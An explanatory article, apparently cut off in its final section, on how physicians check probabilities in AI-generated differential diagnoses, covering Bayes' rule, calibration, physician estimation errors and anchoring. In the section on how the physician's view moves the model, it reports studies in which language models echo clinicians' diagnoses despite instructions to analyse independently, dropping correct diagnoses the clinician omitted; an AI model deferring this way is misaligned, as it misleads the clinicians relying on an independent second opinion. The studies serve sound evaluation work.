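# How Physicians Check the Probabilities in AI-Generated Differential Diagnoses

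## What a diagnosis list with probabilities is and what a reviewer checks

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A physician starts the list early in the consultation, then shortens and reorders it as the history, examination and tests provide more information. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a National Academies report by a US expert committee on diagnostic error, describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, revise the probability of each condition and stop once they know enough to act, which is often well short of certainty. The committee also accepted that most clinicians never calculate these probabilities formally.

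Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write a list of possible diagnoses from a case description and, if prompted, give each one a percentage. When the percentages add up to 100, the list is called a diagnosis distribution. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, point out that 20% and 90% probabilities of pneumonia can mean very different things to a clinician. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about cancer, where probabilities of 0.91 and 0.54 call for different actions even though cancer is the top diagnosis in both cases. The probabilities therefore need checking as well as the diagnoses. In a plausibility review, physicians read the case and the distribution and judge whether the probabilities are reasonable, without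 knowing the patient's final diagnosis.

The following case is invented for illustration and is not clinical guidance. An adult has had chest pain when breathing in for the past two days, and has normal vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature). A model and a physician reviewer each divide 100% probability among the same six entries.

| Entry | Model | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
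| Chest-wall pain (muscle, rib or cartilage) | 30% | 50% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) | 25% | 5% |
| Pneumonia or pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lung) | 15% | 25% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) | 10% | 5% |
| Pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 15% | 10% |

Model and reviewer agree on the most likely cause. They differ fivefold on pulmonary embolism.

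### Pretest probability and Bayes' rule

Each probability in the table depends on how common the condition is among patients like this one and how strongly the findings support it. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, observed that physicians weigh both by intuition, often with serious bias, and recommended Bayes' theorem because it makes the assumptions explicit.

The pretest probability is the probability of a condition before the result of a given test is known. *Likelihood ratios*, a clinical primer with examples from eye medicine, starts with the general population. About 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India have primary open-angle glaucoma, so anyone of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there has a 2.5% probability of having it before a doctor asks any questions. The term is relative to the test. In the chest-pain case, the model's 25% already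 accounts for the history and vital signs, but it is still a pretest probability for the scan or blood test that might come next.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding counts for or against a condition. It is the probability of the finding in people who have the condition, divided by its probability in people who do not. For a positive test result, this equals sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) divided by one minus specificity (the share of people without it who test negative). A test with 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity has a positive likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.09, or 10. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the condition unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

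Bayes' rule combines the two quantities most simply in odds, where the odds are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* illustrates the rule with a pretest probability of 40% and a likelihood ratio of 10. The pretest odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 10 gives odds of 6.7, or a probability of 87% (the article gives 85%, read off a nomogram, a printed scale used in place of the arithmetic). With the eye clinic's starting probability of 2.5%, the same likelihood ratio gives only about 20%. A strong finding does not make a rare condition probable, so a list that gives both patients similar probabilities has left out the starting frequency.

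A reviewer can also use the rule in reverse, to work out how strong a finding would have to be to explain a disagreement with the model. The model's 25% for pulmonary embolism is odds of 1 to 3, and the reviewer's 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The model's odds are a little over 6 times the reviewer's (19/3), so one finding with a likelihood ratio of about 6 would explain the difference. Either the case contains evidence of that strength which the reviewer has discounted, or the model's figure fits a group of patients in whom clots are more common, or the figure is too high.

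In a full list, a new finding changes every entry's probability. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, built a system that questions a patient and updates its full set of candidate diseases after each answer. It multiplies each disease's probability by the probability of that answer under the disease, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities total 1. Suppose a further finding in the chest-pain case is one fifth as probable under pulmonary embolism as under every other entry. Pulmonary embolism drops from 25% to 5%, and the total falls to 80%. Dividing by 0.80 then brings pulmonary embolism to 6.25% and raises chest-wall pain from 30% to 37.5%, although nothing new was learned about the chest wall.

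In their calculation, Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that the findings are independent of one another for a given disease. Real findings, such as fever and sweating, often occur together, and counting each at full strength overstates the evidence. Their system also treats a symptom the patient has denied as evidence, but not a symptom nobody asked about. A reviewer reading a short case description has to make the same distinction.

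### Entries that do not overlap and leave nothing out

A total of 100% is meaningful only if the entries in the list exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

The first problem is overlap between entries. If a list gave 15% to pneumonia and another 15% to "chest infection", a reader could not tell whether the probability of an infection was 15% or 30%, because pneumonia is a chest infection. The invented list avoids a similar problem by putting pneumonia and pleurisy, which often occur together, in one entry. A patient can also have two separate diseases at the same time, such as pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism. A probability distribution can account for this only if everyone reads each entry as the main cause of the present complaint, and a prompt or a review form has to say so.

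Gaps in coverage are harder to notice. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models that attach a probability to each answer option, notes that probabilities over listed options do not explicitly represent the chance that the right answer is not listed. If someone deletes the "other" entry from the chest-pain list and rescales the rest to 100, pulmonary embolism goes from 25% to 29% and chest-wall pain from 30% to 35%, even though the evidence is the same. Including an "other" entry prevents this, but its probability is hard to judge.

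### How the numbers come out of a language model

The plainest method is to ask. Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues (2025), in *Second Opinion Matters*, most of them at the medical AI company Sully AI, published the prompt they used on 500 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a public collection of simulated cases with reference diagnoses. Condensed, it runs:

> Generate a set of differential diagnoses for this patient, with a probability for each. Answer only with a Python dictionary in plain text. The keys are diagnosis names in ICD-10 style; the values are numbers between 0 and 1, "with the sum of all probabilities equal to 1". Add the acronym, if there is one, in parentheses. Write no other text or comments. (The patient's details and answers to a list of questions follow.)

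The prompt requires probabilities that add up correctly and standard diagnosis names from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It does not require an "other" entry, rule out overlapping entries, or specify whether a probability is the chance that a condition is the main cause or only that it is present. For these cases, Kumthekar and colleagues scored whether the reference diagnoses appeared in the list and how high they ranked. They did not score the probabilities, so a list could score well even if its probabilities were badly chosen.

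Gao and colleagues ask for the probability of one condition at a time, such as sepsis, as a percentage. That suits a study of a single disease. But percentages from separate questions may not add up to 100, so anyone who wants a distribution has to adjust them to reach that total.

The numbers can also come from the model's internal calculations. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. As *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains, some providers let users see the logarithms of these probabilities, which can be converted back directly. Gao and colleagues asked a model whether the patient had a given diagnosis, offered the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No", and converted its scores for the two letters into probabilities that add up to 1. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical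 Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) took both the confidence that the model wrote out and the probability of the first token of its label from a single response about a tissue image, so a difference in images could not explain any difference between the two numbers.

A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce the next piece of text, not how likely a patient is to have a disease. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a form of drug poisoning. The name breaks into five tokens. The first, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the rest of the name was highly predictable after it, and the average over the five tokens was 0.754. That average mostly reflected how predictable the spelling was, rather than how likely the diagnosis was. Gao and colleagues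 also found that token probabilities were poor estimates of pretest probability in hospital records.

A third way to get a probability is for the user to submit the same case many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count the answers. If 25 of 100 runs name pulmonary embolism, the figure is 25%. The count measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient with only a fever, for whom influenza, a cold and pneumonia should all remain possible. A model trained on many influenza cases answers "flu" nearly every time, so the count comes out close to 100%. The wording of the prompt also affects the count. A model that gives chest-wall pain a 30% probability, the highest of any cause, may name it in every run if the prompt asks only for the most likely cause. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving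 arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence and found that even its best-performing models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident.

The remaining method fixes the candidates in advance. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten possible diagnoses per case, computed the probability that the model would write each name in full as its answer, and divided each probability by the sum of all ten. The results always add up to 1 and can be compared from one point in a case to the next. But the benchmark's builders had put the confirmed diagnosis on every list, along with nine plausible alternatives, and a physician with a new patient can't be sure that a list includes the correct diagnosis.

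Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring a model's confidence in a single diagnosis, but not in a whole distribution of diagnoses. For the two models they tested, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, stated confidence tracked accuracy more consistently across three sets of cases than methods based on tokens or repeated answers. But it was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on cases adapted from licensing examinations, and no method was best in every test. A reviewer therefore needs to know how a 25% was produced before judging it, because it could be the model's written estimate, a probability computed from its tokens, or the share of repeated answers that gave that diagnosis.

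### Four questions about one list

"Is this a good list?" runs together four questions that call for different evidence.

A reviewer can check whether the list is coherent almost entirely by reading it. The percentages must add up to 100, no two entries may overlap, and an entry must cover the diagnoses not named. Checking for overlap takes some medical vocabulary, but the rest is arithmetic.

To judge whether the list is plausible, a reviewer uses medical judgment to compare each probability with how common the condition is and with the findings in this patient. The two columns for the chest-pain case are equally coherent, but the reviewer still considers the pulmonary embolism figure in one of them wrong.

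Checking whether the probabilities are calibrated requires counting outcomes. Of all the patients to whom a model gives a 25% probability of some condition, about a quarter should turn out to have it. (The National Academies use "calibration" to mean a clinician's growing awareness of their own accuracy through feedback.) A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. Feng and colleagues computed it by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps with more weight on groups with more predictions. They used only the highest probability in each list. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which models divide 100% among four diagnoses, also bases its calibration plots on the top entry. In the chest-pain case, that approach would test the 30% for chest-wall pain but not the disputed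 25% for pulmonary embolism.

A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. In the rheumatology study, one model's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but overconfident on diagnostic case descriptions. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model has used the details of a patient's case. A model that gave every patient with chest pain the average frequency of each diagnosis among such patients would be well calibrated across the group but useless for telling those patients apart.

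Most studies check whether the list contains the true diagnosis, because a confirmed diagnosis gives a yes-or-no answer. This is also the easiest check to pass with bad probabilities. *DDX-TRACE* found that several models included a plausible diagnosis but still placed much of their probability on unacceptable ones. If the chest-pain patient turns out to have pericarditis, the model's list and the reviewer's both include it at 5%. If the cause is chest-wall pain, both lists rank it first. Either way, the two columns get the same score for inclusion and for top rank.

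### Why one outcome does not settle a 25%

A single patient's scan can refute a stated probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%. The model's 25% for pulmonary embolism means that one in four such patients would have one, so it is consistent with either a scan that shows an embolism or a clear scan. The same is true of the reviewer's 5%.

A single patient's outcome gives some evidence about which probability was better, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. A confirmed embolism is five times as probable under the model's figure as under the reviewer's (25% against 5%), so it would noticeably support the model's. A clear scan is much more likely than an embolism under either figure, but it favours the reviewer's by only 95 to 75, a ratio of less than 1.3. Most single patients would therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

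To test the 25% directly, an investigator would need to follow many patients to whom the model gave about that probability of embolism until each had a firm diagnosis. If 5 in 100 had an embolism, the model's figure would be far too high. Such data are slow to collect, and some diagnoses, such as chest-wall pain, are rarely confirmed definitively. A physician reviewer who has seen many patients with this kind of pain and knows the published frequencies can compare the 25% with that background without waiting for the data, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on the reviewer's own sense of probability.

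### At the bedside and in a validation study

A physician with a patient in the room checks a list to decide what to do. The physician can ask another question, repeat the examination or order a test, and is responsible for the result. The 25% matters mainly if it would change the next step. A physician who puts pulmonary embolism at 5% may still test for it, because a missed clot can kill, and may therefore find the model's list adequate.

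Medical training encourages this way of reading. *Clinical Reasoning*, a teaching text from the University of Washington, defines a prioritised differential as the most likely and the most serious diagnoses, so a condition can rank high for either reason. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality writes in its brief *Embracing Uncertainty* that every step of diagnosis involves probabilities between 0 and 100%. But it also observes that discussions of differentials with trainees seldom stress probability and may reward trainees for naming very rare diseases.

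Some designers separate how likely a disease is from how dangerous it would be to miss. The system of Zhou and colleagues uses one set of probabilities for the leading diagnosis and another for deciding which alternatives must stay on the list. In tests on simulated patients, removing the second set lowered accuracy on the leading diagnosis only from 96.4% to 95.4%, but raised their measure of omitted severe diseases from about 30 to 49. *Aletheia* (2026), a decision-support tool for clinics with few resources, does not present the probability as its main signal because its expected calibration error was 0.275 and calibration was worst for the most dangerous conditions. Clinicians instead see a ranking with proportional bars and a severity label.

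In a validation study, the reviewer is checking the model against a written case, often one of many, and has no patient to treat. A 25% probability of pulmonary embolism might be harmless as a prompt to order a scan, but here it is an error if the evidence supports 5%, because the model may overestimate the probability in every similar patient. The study's form therefore needs a question about the probability itself. A reviewer who would reject the 25% might well say yes if asked only whether the chest-pain list is acceptable.

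## How good physicians are at judging diagnostic probabilities

A plausibility review relies on the physician's own judgment of the probabilities, and researchers have measured how large the errors in that judgment are. Some compared physicians' probabilities with figures from the medical literature. Others looked at whether one physician's probabilities for a patient were consistent with each other, and at how much colleagues differed on the same patient. The review itself can add error, because reading the model's answer can change the physician's own.

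### Physicians and two models on the same cases

Two studies of AI models took their physician baseline from an earlier paper survey. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues collected complete answers from 553 US primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019: 290 residents (doctors still in specialist training), 202 attending physicians (fully trained) and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

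The practitioners read four short cases. For each they estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one:

- a 35-year-old smoker with fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds in one part of the chest (chest X-ray for pneumonia)
- a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors (mammogram for breast cancer)
- a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and a normal heart tracing (exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle)
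- a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty passing it (urine culture for a urinary tract infection)

A fifth question gave the practitioners a made-up disease and test and asked only for the arithmetic.

Morgan and colleagues took their reference ranges from systematic reviews where these existed and otherwise from studies that guidelines often cite, and a panel of physicians agreed on the final figures. The ranges therefore come from a careful reading of the literature rather than a count of what happened to patients exactly like these.

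*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same five cases, running each one 100 times with a prompt that required a numerical answer. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. Both studies scored the probabilities themselves, not a ranked list. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the AI results are out of date, but the physicians' results date less quickly. The preprint of the second study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives the median answers side by side.

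| Case and stage | Reference range | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| after a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 94.9% |
| after a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% | 28.5% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| after a negative mammogram | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
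| Cardiac ischaemia, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| after a positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 68.7% | 10.9% |
| after a negative stress test | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1% | 20% | 25.6% | 15% |
| after a positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| after a negative culture | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The practitioners' median is above the reference range in all twelve rows. Morgan and colleagues summarised the overestimate as 2 to 10 times, though it is nearer 20 times for breast cancer before the mammogram. The models did better, but GPT-4's median falls inside the range in only two rows and o1-preview's in only three.

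In the arithmetic question, 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false positives, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%, while GPT-4 answered 2%.

Rodman and colleagues reported that GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' before testing and after a negative result in every case. After a positive result, it was smaller in two cases, similar in two and larger in the urinary case. Some of this advantage came from GPT-4's consistency. Before the urine culture, GPT-4's median was further from the reference range than the practitioners' median, yet its average error was 26 percentage points, compared with their 32, because its 100 answers lay close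 together while some practitioners gave very high figures. A hundred runs of one model should vary less than 553 people, and consistent answers can still be wrong. But a review usually has only a few physicians, so one outlying estimate matters a good deal.

The pneumonia rows show a harder problem for anyone planning a review, because the initial estimates from practitioners and both models were 70% to 80%, when the literature supported at most 42%. A reviewer who thinks the probability is 80% will accept a model's estimate of 70%, and may even consider it a little low. Agreement between physician and model doesn't protect against an error they share. Adding reviewers wouldn't help either, since the median estimate of the 553 practitioners was as far from the literature's range as most of the individual estimates.

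### Wrong starting points and wrong readings of tests

A physician's estimate after a test can be wrong because the physician started with the wrong probability, misjudged the test, or both. Morgan and colleagues separated these errors by using Bayes' rule in reverse to calculate the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's estimates.

For a positive stress test, the median likelihood ratio implied by practitioners' estimates was 21, while the literature supports 2.0 to 2.7. A practitioner who starts at 10% and applies a ratio of 2.7 should arrive at 23%, but the median answer was 70%. For the chest X-ray, most of the error came from the pretest probability. Applying the published ratio of 2.6 to practitioners' pretest estimate of 80% gives 91%, close to their answer of 95%. A negative mammogram barely changed their estimates, with a median ratio of 1.0 when the evidence supports 0.05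 to 0.24.

GPT-4's median estimate rose from 2.5% to 68.7% after a positive stress test, which by the same calculation implies a likelihood ratio of about 86. The median for o1-preview rose from 5% to 10.9%, which implies a ratio of about 2.3, within the published range. A reviewer who shared the typical practitioner's intuition about this test would have accepted GPT-4's figure and judged o1-preview's correct one far too low.

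Seniority made little difference to accuracy. Before testing, attending physicians' estimates were somewhat more accurate than residents' for breast cancer and ischaemia, and slightly less accurate for pneumonia. The survey covered primary care and its median respondent was 32 years old, so a panel of specialists judging cases in their own field might do better. AHRQ also says that clinicians generally overestimate probabilities both before and after testing, and that training in probability as part of clinical work is lacking.

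Telling physicians how accurate a test is does not reliably improve their probability estimates. *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Newman and Kohn, 2018), a draft textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Sox and colleagues, who told paediatricians that a child had a 30% probability of whooping cough and then tested negative. The test had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, so the correct probability after the negative result was 18%. Two-thirds of the paediatricians gave a figure above 30%, as if a negative result made the disease more likely. Those who were told the test's sensitivity and specificity did worse than those who were not.

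Real outcomes are a stronger standard than a range from the literature. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well a ChatGPT model and two experienced intensive care specialists predicted which patients with bleeding from a burst brain artery would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. In the main analysis, the model was no worse than the specialists, within a preset margin, at distinguishing these patients from the others in all three phases of care. But the specialists had used four risk categories, while the model had used a finer probability scale. When the researchers reduced the model's probabilities to the same four categories, they could no longer show that it met the margin in the first phase. A coarse scale can make physicians look worse at distinguishing patients than they are, so reviewers need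 to be able to enter probabilities on the same scale as the model.

### Totals above 100% and wide disagreement

The probabilities physicians give to one patient's possible diagnoses often don't add up to 100%. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003), Cahan and colleagues asked 84 residents and trained physicians in family medicine, internal medicine and cardiology for the probability of each diagnosis that might explain one patient's chest pain. The totals ran from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%, and 65% of the participants went over 100%. Psychologists use the term subadditivity for the tendency to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability of the whole. People also tend to give too little probability to diagnoses that nobody has named.

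A reviewer whose separate estimates add up to more than 100% will tend to find many of the model's probabilities too low. Suppose the model's list adds up to 100% and the reviewer's estimates for the same diagnoses total 137%. The model's probabilities will then be about a quarter lower on average than the reviewer's, even if both lists give the diagnoses the same relative proportions. Asking reviewers for a complete distribution that adds up to 100% reveals the problem before they compare their estimates with the model's. The estimates can also be rescaled afterwards, so that a 65% in a list totalling 137% becomes 47%, but this assumes that the physician inflated every entry by the same factor, which may not be true.

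The physicians also disagreed about individual diagnoses, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points. Newman and Kohn describe the case of a 58-year-old woman with two days of intermittent pressing or burning chest pain. The physicians had her history, examination and a description of her heart tracing. Their estimates of the probability that she had active coronary artery disease ranged from 1% to 99%, with a median of 65%, and the middle half spanned 30 percentage points. The extremes may come from one or two people, so the 30-point range is more useful. Even within that middle half, two reviewers could disagree about whether a model's 55% was too high or too low.

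Some of the spread has to do with what physicians mean by the number. The same group gave aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, an average probability of 16%, and gave lower figures to reflux and anxiety, which are far more common. Newman and Kohn estimate that acute ischaemia is 50 to 500 times as common as dissection among patients with chest pain. If the probability of ischaemia is 65%, the probability of dissection should be between about 0.1% and 1.3%, unless the case contains strong evidence for it. Newman and Kohn think clinicians who are asked for a probability tend to report how worried they are. A review form therefore has to ask explicitly for a probability, not a level of concern.

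Personal experience also skews physicians' estimates. Newman and Kohn cite a survey that asked surgeons to estimate the death rate across their whole hospital. Surgeons in specialties where many patients die, such as neurosurgery, gave figures at least double those of surgeons in specialties where few do. Similarly, a cardiologist and a family doctor reviewing the same list of diagnoses for chest pain may disagree about the probabilities, even if each is accurate about the patients they usually see.

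### What physicians know that the case text leaves out

Physicians' local knowledge is a serious argument against letting the model check their estimates, even though these results could suggest doing so. The probability of a disease depends on the population, and a literature range averages over many clinics. A physician knows who comes to their own clinic, which illnesses are going around this month and which patients tend to play down their symptoms. An estimate that looks too high against the average might therefore be right for the place where that physician works, although it is hard to see how local differences could explain a twentyfold gap for breast cancer.

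Physicians also use information that never reaches the record. Brodeur and colleagues stress that their study tested only text, while clinicians routinely rely on how distressed a patient sounds and on what they can see. In that study, the AI model o1 produced better ranked lists than two attending physicians on 76 emergency cases. At triage, when the least information was available, its list contained the right or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. The physicians, like the model, were working from notes. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write a second opinion without knowing the patient, which is different from making decisions in real time. The emergency-case comparison also scored lists and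 did not include probabilities.

In the urinary case, the question presented the man as having a possible urinary tract infection, but he had bacteria in his urine without symptoms, which is not an infection that needs treating. According to Rodman and colleagues, some clinicians recognised this, but GPT-4 missed it. After a positive culture, at least a quarter of the practitioners put the probability of infection at 30% or less, while the middle half of GPT-4's answers lay between 90% and 95%. The later model's median was also 90%.

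It is less clear how much local knowledge adds when physicians review written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared clinicians with five models on cases written in Kenya, where local knowledge might have favoured the clinicians. Physician raters gave both groups nearly top marks for contextual relevance, which left little room to tell them apart, and scored the models far higher on most of the other ten criteria. But the raters were judging written answers, and a relevant answer can still include a probability that is wrong for the district. A reviewer working from text doesn't have the unrecorded context, so the only local knowledge they can use is how common conditions are in the area. They can put this on the form by naming the kind of clinic they assumed, and someone can then check the claim against the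 clinic's own records.

### How the model's answer moves the reviewer

Even an arbitrary number can shift a physician's estimate. In an experiment by Brewer and colleagues, described by Newman and Kohn, family physicians read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, a low fever and chest pain when breathing in. Half first said whether the chance of a pulmonary embolism was above or below 1%, and the other half whether it was above or below 90%. All of them then gave their own estimates, which averaged 23% in the first group and 53% in the second. This is called anchoring. People start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. A model's estimate looks like an informed opinion, so it would probably shift physicians' estimates at least as much as these arbitrary numbers did.

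Newman and Kohn add that clinicians are probably steadier in their decisions than in their probabilities, but a plausibility review depends on the probabilities.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the stated source of diagnostic advice affects how physicians use it. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the suggestions, six right and two wrong for each participant, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38%. About 28% of the radiologists and 42%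 of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

Every participant received advice on every case, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by right ones. It scored diagnoses, not probabilities. Its most useful result for a review is that radiologists rated the same advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but followed it just as much. A panel could therefore give a model's lists low marks and seem properly sceptical, even though those lists had influenced its own estimates.

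More recent work with language models supports this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions with a model's help. The invitation did not mention that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some of the questions. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. A model that is usually right will raise average accuracy even if physicians accept the mistakes that a review is meant to find.

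*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI model's analysis before or after giving their own. The trial randomly assigned 70 physicians to two groups, which worked on up to six written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first, while the other answered alone, then saw the analysis and could revise. Graders who did not know the source of the answers marked the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps. Physicians working alone averaged 75%. Those who saw the model's analysis second averaged 82%, those who saw it first averaged 85%, and the model by itself averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On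 the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored about 9% better.

Based on those results, a hospital might well let the model go first. But a review requires the physician's opinion formed without the model, which can't be recovered once the model has gone first. The other arm shows how much the model's answer can change a reviewer's opinion. After physicians saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen physicians never discussed the case with the model beyond pasting in the required text, yet all of them changed something.

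The form of an AI's answer affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy, as does its timing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working unaided. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ordered list by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

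GPT-4's step-by-step answers were right in 80% of cases, and the first entry on its lists in 65%, so part of the gain may come from better diagnoses rather than the format. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning also helped physicians find the model's errors. That is plausible, but a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis can also persuade physicians. The study again used diagnoses without percentages. If a panel reads the model's reasoning next to its distribution, it will be rating both, and a high rating might reflect how well the reasoning is written rather than how good the probabilities are.

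### How the physician's view moves the model

Physicians can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues noticed during their trial that the model seemed to follow physicians who had answered first, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. They checked 58 cases afterwards. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 3% of cases when the model had answered first, and in 48% when it had been given the physician's answers.

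Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then tested this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first received only the case, then the case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps. The share of runs in which at least three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, even though the prompt still instructed the model to do its own analysis.

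Models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, though a model could do that just by copying. When the clinician's list left it out, inclusion fell by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher settings. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy in the three models on which the researchers tried it.

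Lopez and colleagues scored lists, so the effect of a clinician's opinion on a model's percentages has yet to be measured. Reviewers can easily overlook this risk because case notes are full of clinicians' opinions. The triage records that Brodeur and colleagues gave to their models included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes contained the treating doctors' assessments. If the notes of a patient with chest pain say "likely embolism", a model's 25% for pulmonary embolism may partly reflect that phrase. If so, when a reviewer reads the same notes and finds 25% reasonable, both judgments draw on the treating doctor's suspicion, and their agreement is a weak test of the model.

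### Writing the estimate down first

When a reviewer puts pulmonary embolism at 5% and the model puts it at 25%, the gap alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong. The survey results suggest that physicians are more likely to overestimate than underestimate, so a reviewer's estimate that is lower than the model's deserves some attention. But this tendency was found across a few primary care cases and can't settle a particular disagreement. A published frequency for similar patients can help, as can the likelihood ratio of whichever finding the reviewer and the model interpret differently. The same check is worth making on a sample of the entries where they agree, because of cases like the pneumonia one.

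This works only if the reviewer's and the model's probabilities are independent. The reviewer should write a full distribution before seeing the model's. The model should produce its own from the same case text, with other clinicians' opinions removed as far as the case allows. Reviewers can, and often should, revise their figures afterwards, since the model's output may reflect something they missed. If the form keeps both the original and revised figures, the difference shows how far the model moved the reviewer, and in which direction.

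Answering before seeing the model seems to add a modest amount of time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who did so took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the model first. Excluding the six participants who deviated from the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half.

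## How reviews are designed and scored

A study needs a way to score the model's probability distribution against the one a reviewer has written. Its designers also have to choose the cases and the reviewers, and decide what the reviewers may know. Researchers faced most of these choices in the 1980s with Pathfinder, a program that produced a full probability distribution over the possible diagnoses. They scored its probabilities more directly than most current studies score a language model's.

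### Pathfinder: a rating and a cost

Pathfinder was an expert system, a program built from a specialist's knowledge, that diagnosed lymph node diseases. A pathologist entered the features visible under the microscope, and the program used Bayes' rule to divide a total probability of 100% among more than 60 diseases. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program. The first assumed that features were independent of one another for a given disease, and the second represented how they depended on one another.

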